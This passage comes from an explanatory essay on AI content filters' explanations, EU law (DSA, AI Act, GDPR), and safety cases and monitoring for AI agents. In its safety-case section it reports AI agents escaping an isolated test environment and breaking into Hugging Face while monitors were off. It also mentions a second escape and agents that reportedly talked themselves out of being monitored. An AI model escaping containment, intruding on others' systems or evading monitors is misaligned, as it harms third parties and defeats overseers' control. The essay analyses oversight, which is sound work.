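Article 86 is outside the chapter with the postponed duties. But it applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems from the Act's list, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain. It also excludes critical infrastructure and covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It would not help a user whose question about a stalled process goes unanswered.

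None of the four provisions sets a test of fidelity. Article 17 comes close because it requires a host to give the facts it relied on, and a host that invents a ground has not done so. But a host can explain convincingly why a post breaks a rule without knowing what made its guard model flag the post. In practice, the host mostly has to justify its decision, and a reader can check that justification against the post and the rule. Article 86 likewise covers the decision and the system's part in it, not the calculation inside the system. It requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful", which a false explanation would hardly be, though the person receiving it might be unable to tell.

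Articles 13 and 14 depend more on understanding and reliance. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a weak safeguard if it does not change which verdicts people accept. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, but the article does not require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs they catch.

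The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, entitles people to information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A plausible reconstruction would not satisfy that wording. The court also held that handing over a complex formula is not enough, so the explanation must be understandable as well.

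Studies of the DSA's public database show how hard it is for outsiders to check platforms' stated reasons. All but the smallest online platforms must submit their statements of reasons to this database. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs examined 156 million statements for *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023). Platforms reported detecting and deciding on most rule-breaking content by automated means, but X, formerly Twitter, reported using none. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Amaury Trujillo and colleagues compared 353 million statements from eight platforms with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent, and that X had the most inconsistencies.

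These researchers could compare one set of company statements with another, but the database does not include the posts, so nobody can use it to judge whether a reason fits its post. It also covers only restrictions, so, like a filter's log of blocks, it omits harmful posts that were left up. Article 15 of the DSA does require companies to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Those figures are closer to what an auditor needs, provided they include missed harm.

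### Filters in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think their most advanced systems are safe enough. A safety case covers the whole system and its use, so a filter's explanation of one verdict can be only a small part of the evidence.

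Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring stops at least 80% of harmful actions by AI agents before they do damage. This requires the filter to be running wherever agents act, to detect the harmful action, and to alert someone who responds in time. With invented figures of 98%, 95% and 90%, and assuming that the three are independent, the result is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.84

Each figure needs its own evidence, such as an inventory of running systems, the tests of recall described above and timed drills. If the developer cites the filter's explanations as evidence of recall, the safety case also needs a claim that the explanations have fidelity, and evidence for that claim.

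In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI, the incident began during cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active. Because the monitors were inactive, even perfect explanations from them would have made no difference to the incident.

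OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026. It covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but not later use of the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers should monitor agents live with high recall, and that priority alerts should reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it leads to harm. Developers should also store transcripts of what agents did so that nobody can alter them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, and that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run.

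The monitoring measures in these reports cover detection, records and response, and none requires a monitor to explain its alerts. OpenAI is more concerned with the monitored model's written reasoning. It recommends hiding that reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that effective monitoring depends on monitorability. In September, OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra had reported reduced monitorability for that model.

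The standard is still developing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI said it planned to require a monitoring safety case for every category of work that its agents run, and to automatically terminate any that fell short. By 1 December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, were proposing that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first limit would focus on monitorability, but that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

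OpenAI's evidence for its own monitoring consists mostly of direct tests. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming (attacks by testers). When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, its current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real break-in. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of this result. OpenAI had also strengthened the monitors after the incident, so the replay tested them on a failure they were meant to catch. In a real escape in September, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes. This is better evidence, but one case does not show how many other escapes the monitors missed.

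OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the September list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Among other things, he worries about relying on a list of risks, which can include only those somebody has thought of.

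### When explanations displace other checks

Reading explanations takes time that reviewers could spend on stronger checks. In Chen, Li and colleagues' experiment, written reasons raised the time tutors took per decision from 5.9 to 10.3 seconds. At those speeds, reviewers could check about 6,100 verdicts in ten hours without reasons, or 3,500 with them. If the filter had allowed all of these cases and none was harmful, the upper bound on missed harm would be about 490 cases per million without reasons and 860 with them. Some explanations do save time, as the tagged phrases did for Snapchat's moderators.

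A greater danger is that managers who see a reason beside every verdict will assume someone has already checked the filter, and will cut the budget for random samples and adversarial tests. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens. The law may encourage these cuts, because a company can meet Article 17 without reviewing any allowed messages. An operator can guard against this by budgeting for sampling and adversarial tests first, and by reporting error rates separately from the number of reasons issued.

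### How much to disclose

Detailed explanations can also help attackers, so an operator has to decide how much to tell each reader. Users who appeal a decision need only the rule, the passage that supposedly broke it and a way to reach a reviewer. Developers and auditors need more, and the operator can give auditors full access under a duty of confidentiality.

Article 17 leaves some room for this, since it requires reasons to be only as specific as reasonably possible in the circumstances. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling offers a model for disputes. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's. A similar procedure for filters would let an independent body decide whether a security concern is real or an excuse.

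Secrecy also gives limited protection, because attackers can learn something from the filter's verdicts alone. It leaves outside researchers with less information for finding and reporting faults. A company could publish its overall recall, false-positive rate and sample sizes. Customers would learn much about the filter's reliability from these figures, which would be of little use to attackers trying to get past it. The breakdown by type of attack is more sensitive and could go only to auditors.

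### Appeals and repairs

Stated reasons can help users contest a filter's decisions even if they don't certify the filter. A user who is told only that a message "violates our policies" has to guess what to contest. If the stated reason is "instructions for violence", the user can reply that the message was about a computer process, and a reviewer can settle the dispute by reading one sentence. Under Article 20 of the DSA, online platforms may not decide such complaints by automated means alone.

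An appeal can succeed even when the stated reason lacks fidelity. Suppose a filter blocks a message because of its poor English but cites violence. The reviewer finds no violence and lifts the block. The stated reason misdescribed how the filter decided, but it committed the company to a claim that someone could check. The bias against poor English remains, and each successful appeal looks like an isolated mistake unless the company also compares how often it blocks different groups. Appeal figures also omit users whom a block discouraged from appealing and harmful messages that the filter allowed.

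Developers can use the reasons given for blocks that were overturned on appeal to form hypotheses about what went wrong. Suppose 120 of 200 overturned blocks cited the violence clause and involved technical questions. A developer might add an exception for technical language and test the filter on new prompts. If wrongful blocks of technical questions fell from 8% to 2%, and recall on violent requests stayed the same, the repair would have worked, whether or not the original reasons accurately described how the filter made its decisions. If the wrongful blocks continued, the developer would know to look for another cause.
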